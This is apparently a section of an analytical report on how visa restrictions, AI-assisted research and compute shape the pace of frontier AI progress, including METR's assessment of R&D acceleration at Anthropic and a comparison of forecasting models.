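A chip ban leaves a company with less computing power, but a visa ban may only move a researcher to a job in another country, sometimes with the same employer. No government has suddenly removed a large share of a frontier AI company's researchers, so the evidence on what these researchers contribute comes from restrictions that mostly affect other people, and from studies of mathematicians, chemists and ordinary technology companies.

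### Whom the restrictions affect

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreigners for skilled jobs for up to six years. In September 2025 President Trump required employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition to hire a worker who is outside the United States. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026), employers do not owe this fee for people who already hold the visa, or for people in the country who are extending their stay or switching from another visa. A company could therefore hire a foreign student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to hire an equally good graduate living in Zurich.

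Courts have disagreed about the fee. A court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, a court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and an appeals court refused on 24 July to reinstate it during the government's appeal, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). In September, Trump extended the requirement for another year, and a California judge blocked it again at the end of that month. The government has appealed that ruling too, and National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) reports that a hearing on its request to pause the California case is due on 14 January 2027. Immigration officials have begun approving some petitions without payment, but they will collect the fee again if the court orders are lifted, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* (2026).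 Employers therefore faced an enforceable fee for only about ten months, and some probably postponed hiring in the hope that a court would strike it down.

The fall in H-1B registrations after the $100,000 visa fee took effect is a poor measure of how many AI researchers the United States lost. According to White House figures in Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026), employers had paid the fee for only a little over 700 petitions, and requests to process visas at consulates abroad fell by nearly 97 percent. The largest outsourcing firms cut their registrations for the annual visa lottery from 24,946 to 2,055, while the share of registrants with at least an American master's degree rose from 45.1 to 66.1 percent. Total registrations fell by nearly 40 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing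 legal battle* (2026). Together these figures imply that registrations from people with American master's degrees fell by only about 12 percent, while all others fell by 63 percent. Registrations still exceeded the roughly 85,000 visas available each year, so the fall mainly changed who got a visa.

The fee also matters far more to a university than to a frontier company. It exceeds a year's pay for a postdoctoral researcher earning $70,000. A company bringing in 200 researchers from abroad would owe $20 million, about 3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research salaries in 2024. Companies can also use the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability, which carries no such fee. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists it among the visa categories that employers underuse (IFP 2026). A separate government proposal would charge about $103,000 for every H-1B visa subject to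 the annual limit, including those for students already in the country. It would affect more of the people frontier companies hire, but the fee would still be small compared with what those companies pay.

The limits on Chinese graduate students are older. A proclamation that took effect in June 2020 bars graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, who have ties to Chinese institutions that the US government links to military technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. In May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the government would also revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later Trump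 said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

Courts have also stopped new rules that applied to foreign students of every nationality. One would have limited most stays to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. A judge blocked it in September 2026 and struck it down in November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). Another restricted internships during a degree, and Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) reports that a judge suspended it the next day. An event study that treats either announcement as a lasting restriction would measure a rule that officials enforced briefly or not at all, although some students may have changed their plans anyway.

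Texas and Florida have gone further with their own employees. Texas froze new H-1B applications for state-funded jobs in January 2026, and Florida restricted them at public universities in March (The Scientist, 2026). Florida had also restricted hiring from China and six other countries since 2023. A researcher in Florida told The Scientist that between a third and half of their laboratory had always been international. The H-1B limits don't apply to private companies, so they could affect frontier AI only through the students and ideas that public universities produce.

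China makes it harder for some AI workers to leave the country. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that officials had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. In September the government extended the requirement to some of their families, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Nobody outside the government knows how many people the rule covers. It doesn't apply to Chinese researchers who already live abroad, but it gives them a reason not to come home, since they might be unable to leave again. It could also encourage young engineers to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

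### What happened when scientists moved

The evidence from earlier migrations is better because politics or chance decided where people worked. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran studied the arrival of more than 300 Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart, and the Soviets had been strong in some fields and weak in others. They could therefore compare American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet research with those whose work hardly did.

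After 1992, Americans in the overlapping fields published less than expected from their earlier careers. They also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers made up for this decline, so the total output of American mathematics was about what it would have been without the émigrés.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) came to a much more positive conclusion in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. They compared American patents in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States with American patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields of all dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, as an instrument, and again found a substantial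 increase. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, while the productivity of those already there changed little.

H-1B lotteries come closer to a controlled experiment. When employers request more visas than the annual limit allows, the government has traditionally drawn lots, so chance decides which companies get them. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched lottery records for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years to tax and patent data. Winning extra visas raised a company's total employment moderately at most, because the new arrivals largely displaced other workers. The extra visas had no significant effect on patents.

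Start-ups seem to benefit more. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2022) found that start-ups that won a larger share of their visa lottery applications were more likely to raise further funding and to be bought or go public. They also received more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2024) used a later lottery and found that winning companies grew and, on average, did not displace American-born workers.

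Future lottery studies will be harder because the government now gives better-paid applicants a higher chance of selection. A company that wins more visas may therefore simply pay more. Researchers will need to compare applicants at the same wage level, which leaves them with smaller samples.

Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied what multinational companies do when they can't get visas. The annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on these visas were affected more than others, and they expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Research-intensive jobs were among the most affected. Glennon estimates that each rejected visa led to roughly 0.4 extra jobs abroad at a typical multinational, and about 0.9 at the most international ones.

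### Why the findings differ

The American mathematicians worked in a field with a nearly fixed number of good university posts. When a strong Soviet mathematician took one, someone who might have been almost as productive went without. If a department with 20 posts hires five émigrés, it still has 20 mathematicians, and its output rises only to the extent that the five émigrés are more productive than the five people they replace. Adding candidates therefore does little when the number of jobs stays the same, even if mathematicians are productive.

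The chemists brought knowledge that few Americans had. They could train others, who then made inventions of their own, and companies could create new jobs to exploit the results. The conclusion also depends on the measure used. Borjas and Doran found that competing Americans were harmed, but the total output of American mathematics held steady, and the total matters more for forecasting progress.

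The lottery studies measure the value of one more worker to a company that applied for one. Many of those workers wrote ordinary business software, which is unlikely to produce many patents. The studies also cannot capture benefits that spread to companies that lost the lottery.

The multinationals Glennon studied partly offset their losses of research staff in the United States with gains in other countries. Someone who counted only their US staff would see research employment fall and might blame that for any later slowdown, even if the same people were working on the same projects in Vancouver.

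Frontier AI companies have some features of each case. They have the money to create new jobs, so university posts are a poor comparison. But they may not have enough chips for every researcher's experiments. If every cluster is already busy, a new researcher's experiment displaces someone else's, just as an émigré mathematician displaced an American from a post. Extra researchers then help only to the extent that they choose better experiments. The value of a new arrival therefore depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, the same elasticity that nobody has measured well.

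How much arriving researchers contribute also depends on what they know. Most of what a university researcher knows is available in papers, but a researcher from a rival frontier company may know unpublished training methods that could save a new employer months of work. These researchers can often change companies without crossing a border, and visa data do not record those moves.

### What is known about AI

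No published study appears to have measured how a visa restriction affects frontier AI capability. The closest work, *Building a Wall Around Science* by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), covers science more broadly. It compares the careers of ethnically Chinese students with those of other students as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also fell by 2 to 6 percent.

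These results show that political tension can redirect researchers even without a formal ban, but not that AI progress slowed. The Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors found that America's share of researchers fell over a similar period, but the number of researchers there grew, so even that series shows no obvious shock to the supply.

To connect a visa rule to capability, an analyst has to establish several links in turn. Suppose a frontier company has 1,000 researchers and plans to hire 400 more in a year. A tenth of the new hires would come from abroad, a restriction blocks half of those, and the company replaces half of the blocked hires with equally good researchers. It ends the year with 1,390 researchers instead of 1,400. If researchers account for between one third and two thirds of the weight in research effort, effort is 0.2 to 0.5 percent lower than it would have been without the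 restriction.

If half of the frontier's 14 ECI points a year come from better algorithms, and algorithmic progress is proportional to effort, the company loses at most about 0.03 points in a year. The margin of error on a single frontier model's score is about 100 times larger. The effect is small because the restriction removed few of the company's researchers, so we can't infer from it what losing half of them would do. Each number in this estimate could be larger, but the company's loss will usually be a much smaller percentage than the fall in visas.

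Restrictions on students could have larger effects, though much later. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Amy Nice writes that she, Michael Clemens and Jeremy Neufeld estimate that new policies will reduce the flow of foreign science and engineering talent through American universities by at least a third. Foreigners made up nearly two thirds of graduate students in AI and semiconductor programmes, according to Defense One's *To Protect America, Loosen Visa Caps for STEM Experts* (2022). If AI programmes lost a third of their incoming foreign students and left the places empty, the entering class would shrink by about 22 percent, or by 11 percent if they filled half of the places with Americans or other foreigners.

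Students who start a doctorate in 2026 will mostly finish in 2031 or later. If each year's graduates make up a tenth of the researchers companies could hire, the first smaller class would reduce that pool by 1 to 2 percent, and the loss would grow as more small classes graduated. Many of the missing students would otherwise have stayed in the United States. CSET's *Foreign Brains Help America Compete* describes older research which found that more than 80 percent of foreigners with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years. A study of frontier companies in 2027 would miss nearly all of the loss. Some effects could arrive sooner because doctoral students also do research and internships, but most of that work is outside the frontier companies.

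### Moving a researcher and removing one

The size of the loss also depends on whose progress the forecaster cares about. If, for example, 100 researchers can't get American visas, their employer might hire 40 of them in its foreign offices, while 40 join other AI developers abroad and 20 leave AI research. The second column of the table shows the effect in numbers of people. The third is based on the assumption that the 80 who continue AI research abroad are 25 percent less productive than they would have been in America.

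| | Researchers lost | Loss in American-equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
| The employer | 60 | 70 |
| The world | 20 | 40 |

The 25 percent is an assumption, but moving can affect productivity. In *The Global Race for Talent*, Prato (2025) found that inventors who moved between Europe and the United States increased their patenting by a third or more. Losing a gain of one third would reduce output by 25 percent. Some inventors may have moved because their careers were already improving, in which case the move itself contributed less. But a researcher who moves to a country with fewer chips could lose more than 25 percent of their output.

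If the employer is the only frontier company involved, the frontier's loss is between 40 and 70. It is near 70 if the other developers keep their discoveries secret, and closer to 40 if they publish everything and the employer can use it. An analyst who counted visas would use 100, which is too high in either case. Counting visas has the same problem when a government tries to attract researchers, because someone who moves from a London laboratory to a San Francisco one adds to America's total but not to the world's.

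China's travel rules don't remove anyone from research either, but they make it harder to exchange know-how that people never write down. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst at RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, calls this know-how the "tacit layer" and warns that it will stop moving. Both countries would probably lose from this, but the loss would be very hard to measure because no one records what researchers would have told each other informally at conferences.

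### Exceptional people and higher bids

Averages could be misleading if a few people produce most of the important ideas, as citation counts suggest. Waldinger's finding that German departments suffered most when they lost stars supports this view. Chinese officials seem to agree, since they restrict people according to individual importance as well as seniority.

Researchers' pay is further evidence of their role. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, mentions American salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Such pay can make sense when researchers control a lot of compute. A company that spends $1 billion on experiments would gain about $50 million from someone who made them 5 percent more productive. However, companies also pay to keep people away from rivals. That part of the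 pay reflects the value of being ahead and doesn't necessarily speed up the field.

Sudden deaths are a harsher test of what exceptional people contribute. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent academic life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that outsiders published more in a star scientist's field after the star died. So a star's death can do lasting harm to collaborators while the field loses much less, partly because newcomers try ideas that the star might have discouraged.

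Frontier companies, however, can probably outbid almost anyone for the people they know they want. A $100,000 visa fee is 1 percent of a $10 million pay package. A company can also apply for an O-1A visa, open an office where the person lives or hire someone similar from a university. On this view, visa limits barely change who works at the frontier, and the losses fall on universities and start-ups that can't match the offers. A study of frontier companies alone would then find no effect, even if the restriction had reduced the research those companies draw on.

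Bidding for researchers can't increase the number of exceptional ones, and it helps only with people whose talent is already visible. The O-1A visa requires a record of achievement, which a 22-year-old applying for a doctorate rarely has. The United States has 4 percent of the world's population (Neufeld 2026), so most people who will turn out to be exceptional are born elsewhere. Many of those who come to America arrive as students, years before their best work, when companies don't yet know to bid for them. If a visa rule keeps such a student out of research altogether, the loss won't show up in comparisons of companies or countries.

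## Attributing a speed-up when AI does part of the research

Frontier companies can also add research labour by running more copies of their own models. This labour doesn't show up in headcount figures and isn't limited by visa rules. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how much these copies have sped up one company's progress.

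### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data they saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many domains, records of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests and later removed most of the strongest evidence from a report of about 100 pages, so outsiders can follow the first steps of METR's argument much better than the last step.

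METR got its 1.9-fold figure by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the ECI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the models gained as much in the last year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 estimate covers statistical noise in the trend. In its more cautious overall judgement, METR puts the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about the evidence.

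The slope after October 2025 includes three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card (the technical report released with a new model) for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

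Including unreleased models makes sense, because otherwise a company that delayed a release for safety reasons would appear to have slowed its research. But analysts need to date all models the same way. Suppose a company gains 10 points every 12 months and releases each model three months after training it. If an analyst dates the last released model by its release and the next, unreleased model by the end of its training, the gap shrinks from 12 months to nine, and the pace appears to rise by a third.

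METR then ruled out faster growth in training compute, which would have had to be enormous to explain the change. Suppose a company's pace rose 1.9-fold, from 8 points a year to 15.2. If one log unit of effective compute is worth 6.5 points, its training compute growth would have had to rise from 5-fold to 15-fold a year. If a log unit is worth 3.7 points, it would have had to rise to 35-fold. Anyone with access to the company's records would notice a change that large, so this step is fairly convincing even though the records aren't public.

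The last step was to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's best guess is about 80 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes. Any of these might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. The 80 percent applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year before it, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

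Ruling out other causes one at a time can miss their combined effect. A breakthrough in January, a new dataset in April and a few good hires in July could together keep a company ahead of its old trend for most of a year, even if none of them could do so alone. Anthropic's records of which employees had contributed to which advances may have helped METR check for this, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. The figure is best treated as the judgement of well-informed people. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says only that about 80 percent of the acceleration "could be" due to AI.

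### What 80 percent of a speed-up means

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, there are two ways to calculate how much AI alone has raised the pace.

If contributions add, the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If contributions multiply, the 80 percent is a share of the logarithm of the speed-up, so AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes multiplied it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

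The table repeats the calculation across METR's range.

| Overall speed-up | Due to AI, if contributions add | Due to AI, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.74 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 2.41 times |

The choice of method matters less than AI's share of the speed-up, and much less than the uncertainty about the overall speed-up. If AI were responsible for only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.5 or 1.41, depending on the method.

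The difference between an overall doubling and a doubling due to AI could matter for policy. Rodriguez describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the speed-up, AI alone would double the pace only once the overall speed-up reached 2.25 times (if contributions add) or 2.38 times (if they multiply). METR's central estimate is below both figures, but its range includes them. Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the report and Anthropic's policy suggest that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

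The 80 percent refers to AI's share of the speed-up, not its share of all progress. If the pace doubled and AI added 0.8 of the old pace, AI accounts for 40 percent of current progress. That 40 percent includes only the extra help since the earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers already had some assistance from AI.

If overall progress doubles while training compute contributes the same amount as before, algorithmic progress must more than double. Suppose compute supplied half of the old pace. The contribution of algorithms then has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total pace. In the idea equation, this requires three times as much research effort as before if λ is one, or nine times as much if λ is one half, and somewhat more if ideas have become harder to find. METR makes a similar point about why a large acceleration would be surprising. Because of diminishing returns and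 the dependence on compute, other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably, according to the opening of its report, which appears in German translation as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### Why METR gave little weight to a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

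Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in METR (2026), its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, for problems including the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and people's difficulty in giving well-calibrated answers. METR had seen the last problem in its own 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

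That trial used much weaker models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent tools do speed developers up, but METR no longer considers the original trial design reliable. This makes self-reports harder to check at a time when they have become more extreme.

Accurate answers could still mislead, because a company's research involves several kinds of work. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes coding 12 times as fast and nothing else changes, a job that took 100 hours now takes 54, so research is only 1.85 times as fast. People may also start doing things they wouldn't have bothered with before AI. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at making charts, but the 11 extra charts may be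 worth very little.

Thomas Kwa, writing for himself, tried to avoid the problem by using the amount of code Anthropic produces. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double code output in the example above, where half of all time goes to other work. A larger rise would suggest that the bottleneck is less strict, and Kwa infers that the company's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One reader replied that AI lets their team test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. Code output measures activity, so it has the same weakness as counting papers.

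The gap between 12 and 2 is smaller than it first appears, because large individual gains and a modest overall speed-up could both be real if doubling overall progress can require nine times the research effort. But many other numbers would fit a doubling equally well, depending on how much coding matters, how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how much training compute contributes. METR says only that its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

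### Other explanations for the faster trend

A single large improvement could raise a company's average pace for a year without changing its long-run trend. Suppose a company normally gains 8 points a year. If its pace doubles, it gains 16 points in the first year and 32 in two. If it instead makes a one-time jump of 8 points and then continues at its old pace, it also gains 16 points in the first year, but only 24 in two. To tell these cases apart after one year, an analyst has to look at the models within that year.

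According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress otherwise. The three unreleased models make this much less plausible, because they came after Mythos and lie above a line continuing from it at the old slope. But with only three models from about four months, a second jump would look much the same as faster progress. A sudden increase in model size could also have caused a jump, but METR's finding on training compute makes that less likely.

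Reasoning models explain an earlier acceleration better than they explain this one. Epoch AI, which found the steeper trend for reasoning models, noted that within the same few months developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more compute when answering and trained them to write out their reasoning. In a forum comment, Matheus Popst argues that the acceleration on the ECI began at least 18 months before AI coding help could have mattered. He dates useful help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

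Popst's timing is evidence against crediting AI assistance with the 2024 acceleration. It is quite compatible with METR's conclusion, because useful coding help would have arrived a month before the point where METR splits the trend. Reasoning models also arrived during METR's baseline period, so switching to them should have raised both the earlier and later slopes. Still, the episode shows that a company's pace can double without much help from AI.

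A related explanation is that reinforcement learning started from a very low base. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster trend will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 of every 100 units of training compute and the company increases it tenfold. Total training compute rises by only 9 percent, so the increase would barely show in a record of the total. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, another tenfold increase would be very expensive. METR had separate compute data for different kinds of training and could have looked for this pattern, but the public can't see what it found. Anthropic's progress had not slowed by October 2026, which is some evidence against the prediction, though a slowdown in 2027 could still support it.

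Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR says it might be overstating the acceleration, in part because the company's growth rate was unusually low between 2023 and 2025. If a normal pace for those years would have been a quarter higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5. Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier fits this explanation, since that trend stayed at about 14 points a year while Anthropic sped up. But it covers only released models, so it would miss an acceleration inside the companies. Catching up also gets harder near the front, where a company has less to copy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's three internal models are better than anything the public has seen, so copying probably explains little of its most recent progress.

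The meaning of a speed-up depends on the benchmarks used to measure it. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may have been the one measure to show no acceleration because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. METR accepts the limitation and makes its claim only about well-specified tasks. But it also saw evidence that growth on the index has sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects.

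Anthropic also estimated a speed-up, though a smaller one than METR did. According to thezvi, the system card for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, put it at 1.5 times or more. Much of the increase from that figure to the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9 may reflect which models each estimate included, rather than a speed-up that was growing by the week.

METR thought Anthropic's August risk report was too reassuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic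 had mixed incentives, because faster progress appeals to investors and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but crossing a threshold brings costly obligations. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

The most direct test would be to remove AI assistance and measure how much progress slows. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev essay critical of Anthropic's safety pledges, reports that the company announced something similar on 30 November. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The essay objects that nobody outside the company can verify the wait. Even a verified wait would reveal very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a company's old pace was 8 points a year and AI raised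 it by 80 percent, losing *all* AI assistance for 14 days would reduce progress by about a quarter of a point.

### When chips supply the labour

METR's finding about training compute is consistent with chips contributing to the speed-up, because AI assistants run on chips and a company that uses more assistants needs more research inference compute. The part of the speed-up attributed to AI therefore overlaps with the part attributed to compute. Earlier chips and researchers also produced the models that now assist, so some of the credit given to AI could go to those earlier inputs instead.

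OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The company didn't publish the shares, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, 90 percent of research compute would still have been available for other work, and the share could grow at most another tenfold. Once all of its research compute was going to these models, OpenAI could get more AI labour only by adding chips or by getting more work out of each one.

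Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models inference compute as a form of research labour. In the model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only a share, which Tadepalli calls capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the number of chips gives the supply of AI labour, measured in equivalent researchers. A company assigns people and AI to tasks to produce the most research.

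Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The table applies his formula to an invented company with 1,000 researchers and an AI that can do half of all research tasks.

| AI labour, in equivalent researchers | Research capacity, in equivalent researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 2,420 |
| 3,000 | 3,150 |
| Unlimited | 5,910 |

The company has 1,000 researchers in every row, but its research capacity varies almost sixfold. An analyst who used headcount as the labour input would see no growth in labour and attribute the whole increase to better algorithms or more talented staff. Total wages would also miss the AI labour, because the company pays for it through its compute budget.

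Counting the chips that run AI assistants is a better start, but one chip can supply very different amounts of labour depending on the model it runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, as in the step from the second row to the third. The last row shows that people still have to do half of the tasks however many copies the company runs, unless the model becomes more capable. When Tadepalli calibrated the model with data on recent progress and allowed for uncertainty in each input, efficiency had a lower return than capability in 80 percent of his simulations, so it was more often the constraint.

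Restricting hardware then also restricts labour. If the invented company starts with AI labour equal to 3,000 researchers and loses half of the chips that supply it, its research capacity falls by 23 percent, even if no human researchers leave. This figure covers only the lost labour, because Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. The same restriction would usually reduce the number of experiments as well.

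A simpler example combines the two losses. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, and a company has 1,000 researchers plus AI that does the work of another 1,000. If the company loses half its chips and cuts every use of them equally, experimental compute and AI labour both halve, so total labour falls from 2,000 to 1,500 and research effort falls by 39 percent. An analyst who assumed that labour came only from people would predict a fall of 29 percent.

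The company could cut some uses more than others, running fewer experiments to keep its assistants working, or the reverse, depending on which hurt it less. It might also rent AI labour from another developer, whose chips could be in another country. Chip controls would then do less damage than the example suggests, unless the government also restricted foreigners' access to the models, as the United States did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

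Evidence from earlier chip and visa restrictions becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. In 2022 a chip shortage limited Chinese developers' training runs and experiments but barely reduced their research labour, because models were still of little help with research. The same percentage cut today would also reduce the number of AI assistants they could run. Visa limits may now do less harm where AI can do the work a blocked researcher would have done, but a company may lose more than it would have in 2022 if that researcher would have directed many AI assistants.

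## How forecasting models turn inputs into dates

To turn an elasticity into a date, a forecasting model needs a projected path for each input and a level of capability that counts as arrival. The main models differ in which of these they fix in advance, how they incorporate researchers and compute, and which number the modeller had to guess.

### Models built around effective compute

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of this kind in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI can do more of the economy's cognitive tasks as effective compute grows. The user sets how much effective compute AI would need to do all of these tasks, and how much less it would need to do a fifth of them. Once AI starts doing tasks in chip design and software research, both fields speed up, so effective compute grows faster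 and AI can do still more tasks.

Forecasters have to guess how much more effective compute full automation needs than automating a fifth of tasks, and this guess has a large effect on the result. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and full automation needs 10,000 times as much, the transition takes four years, compared with two years if it needs 100 times as much. Feedback would shorten both periods. Forecasters can't determine the multiple from past data because nobody has seen AI automate everything.

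Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links automation to effective compute, but it calculates investment instead of taking it as given. One part of the model converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute. Another converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each. The last part calculates economic output, some of which pays for more AI. The model assumes that a single planner for the whole economy chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. By default, this planner foresees the future perfectly.

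This makes GATE useful for studying how spending responds to a change. If a user makes chip production harder to expand, the planner adjusts every other investment too. But real companies compete and can't foresee the payoff, so the calculated path is closer to an ideal than to a prediction of what they will spend. An optional setting adds uncertainty about the amount of compute needed for automation, and this uncertainty should usually lower investment.

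GATE represents research as money spent on hardware and software. To model a visa rule that removes researchers without changing anyone's budget, a user would have to lower the return to research spending and guess by how much. GATE also leaves out the supply and quality of data, and it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. It is therefore better suited to questions about the wider economy than to comparing the contributions of researchers and chips.

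### A forecast based on compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues ask how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. Their main model has no researchers in it. If H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and E is experimental compute, the two equations are

H = F(A × T)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The second is the idea equation with experimental compute in place of research effort. Whitfill and colleagues defend this choice as plausible and simple but concede that others may contest it. The substitution rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep speeding up progress without more chips.

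The forecast follows in three steps. A and T multiply, so one percent more of either lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, ε:

growth of H = ε × (growth of T + growth of A)

In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute:

growth of H = ε × (growth of T + λ/β × growth of E)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow as fast as the total:

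growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. The forecast doesn't require separate estimates of ε and λ/β, because ε × (1 + λ/β) equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same steady rate up to 2025, so the ratio is about one. The separate estimates, 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, give 0.89, which is reasonably close.

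The steady historical ratio is weak evidence that compute alone drives algorithms, however, because staff grew at the same time.

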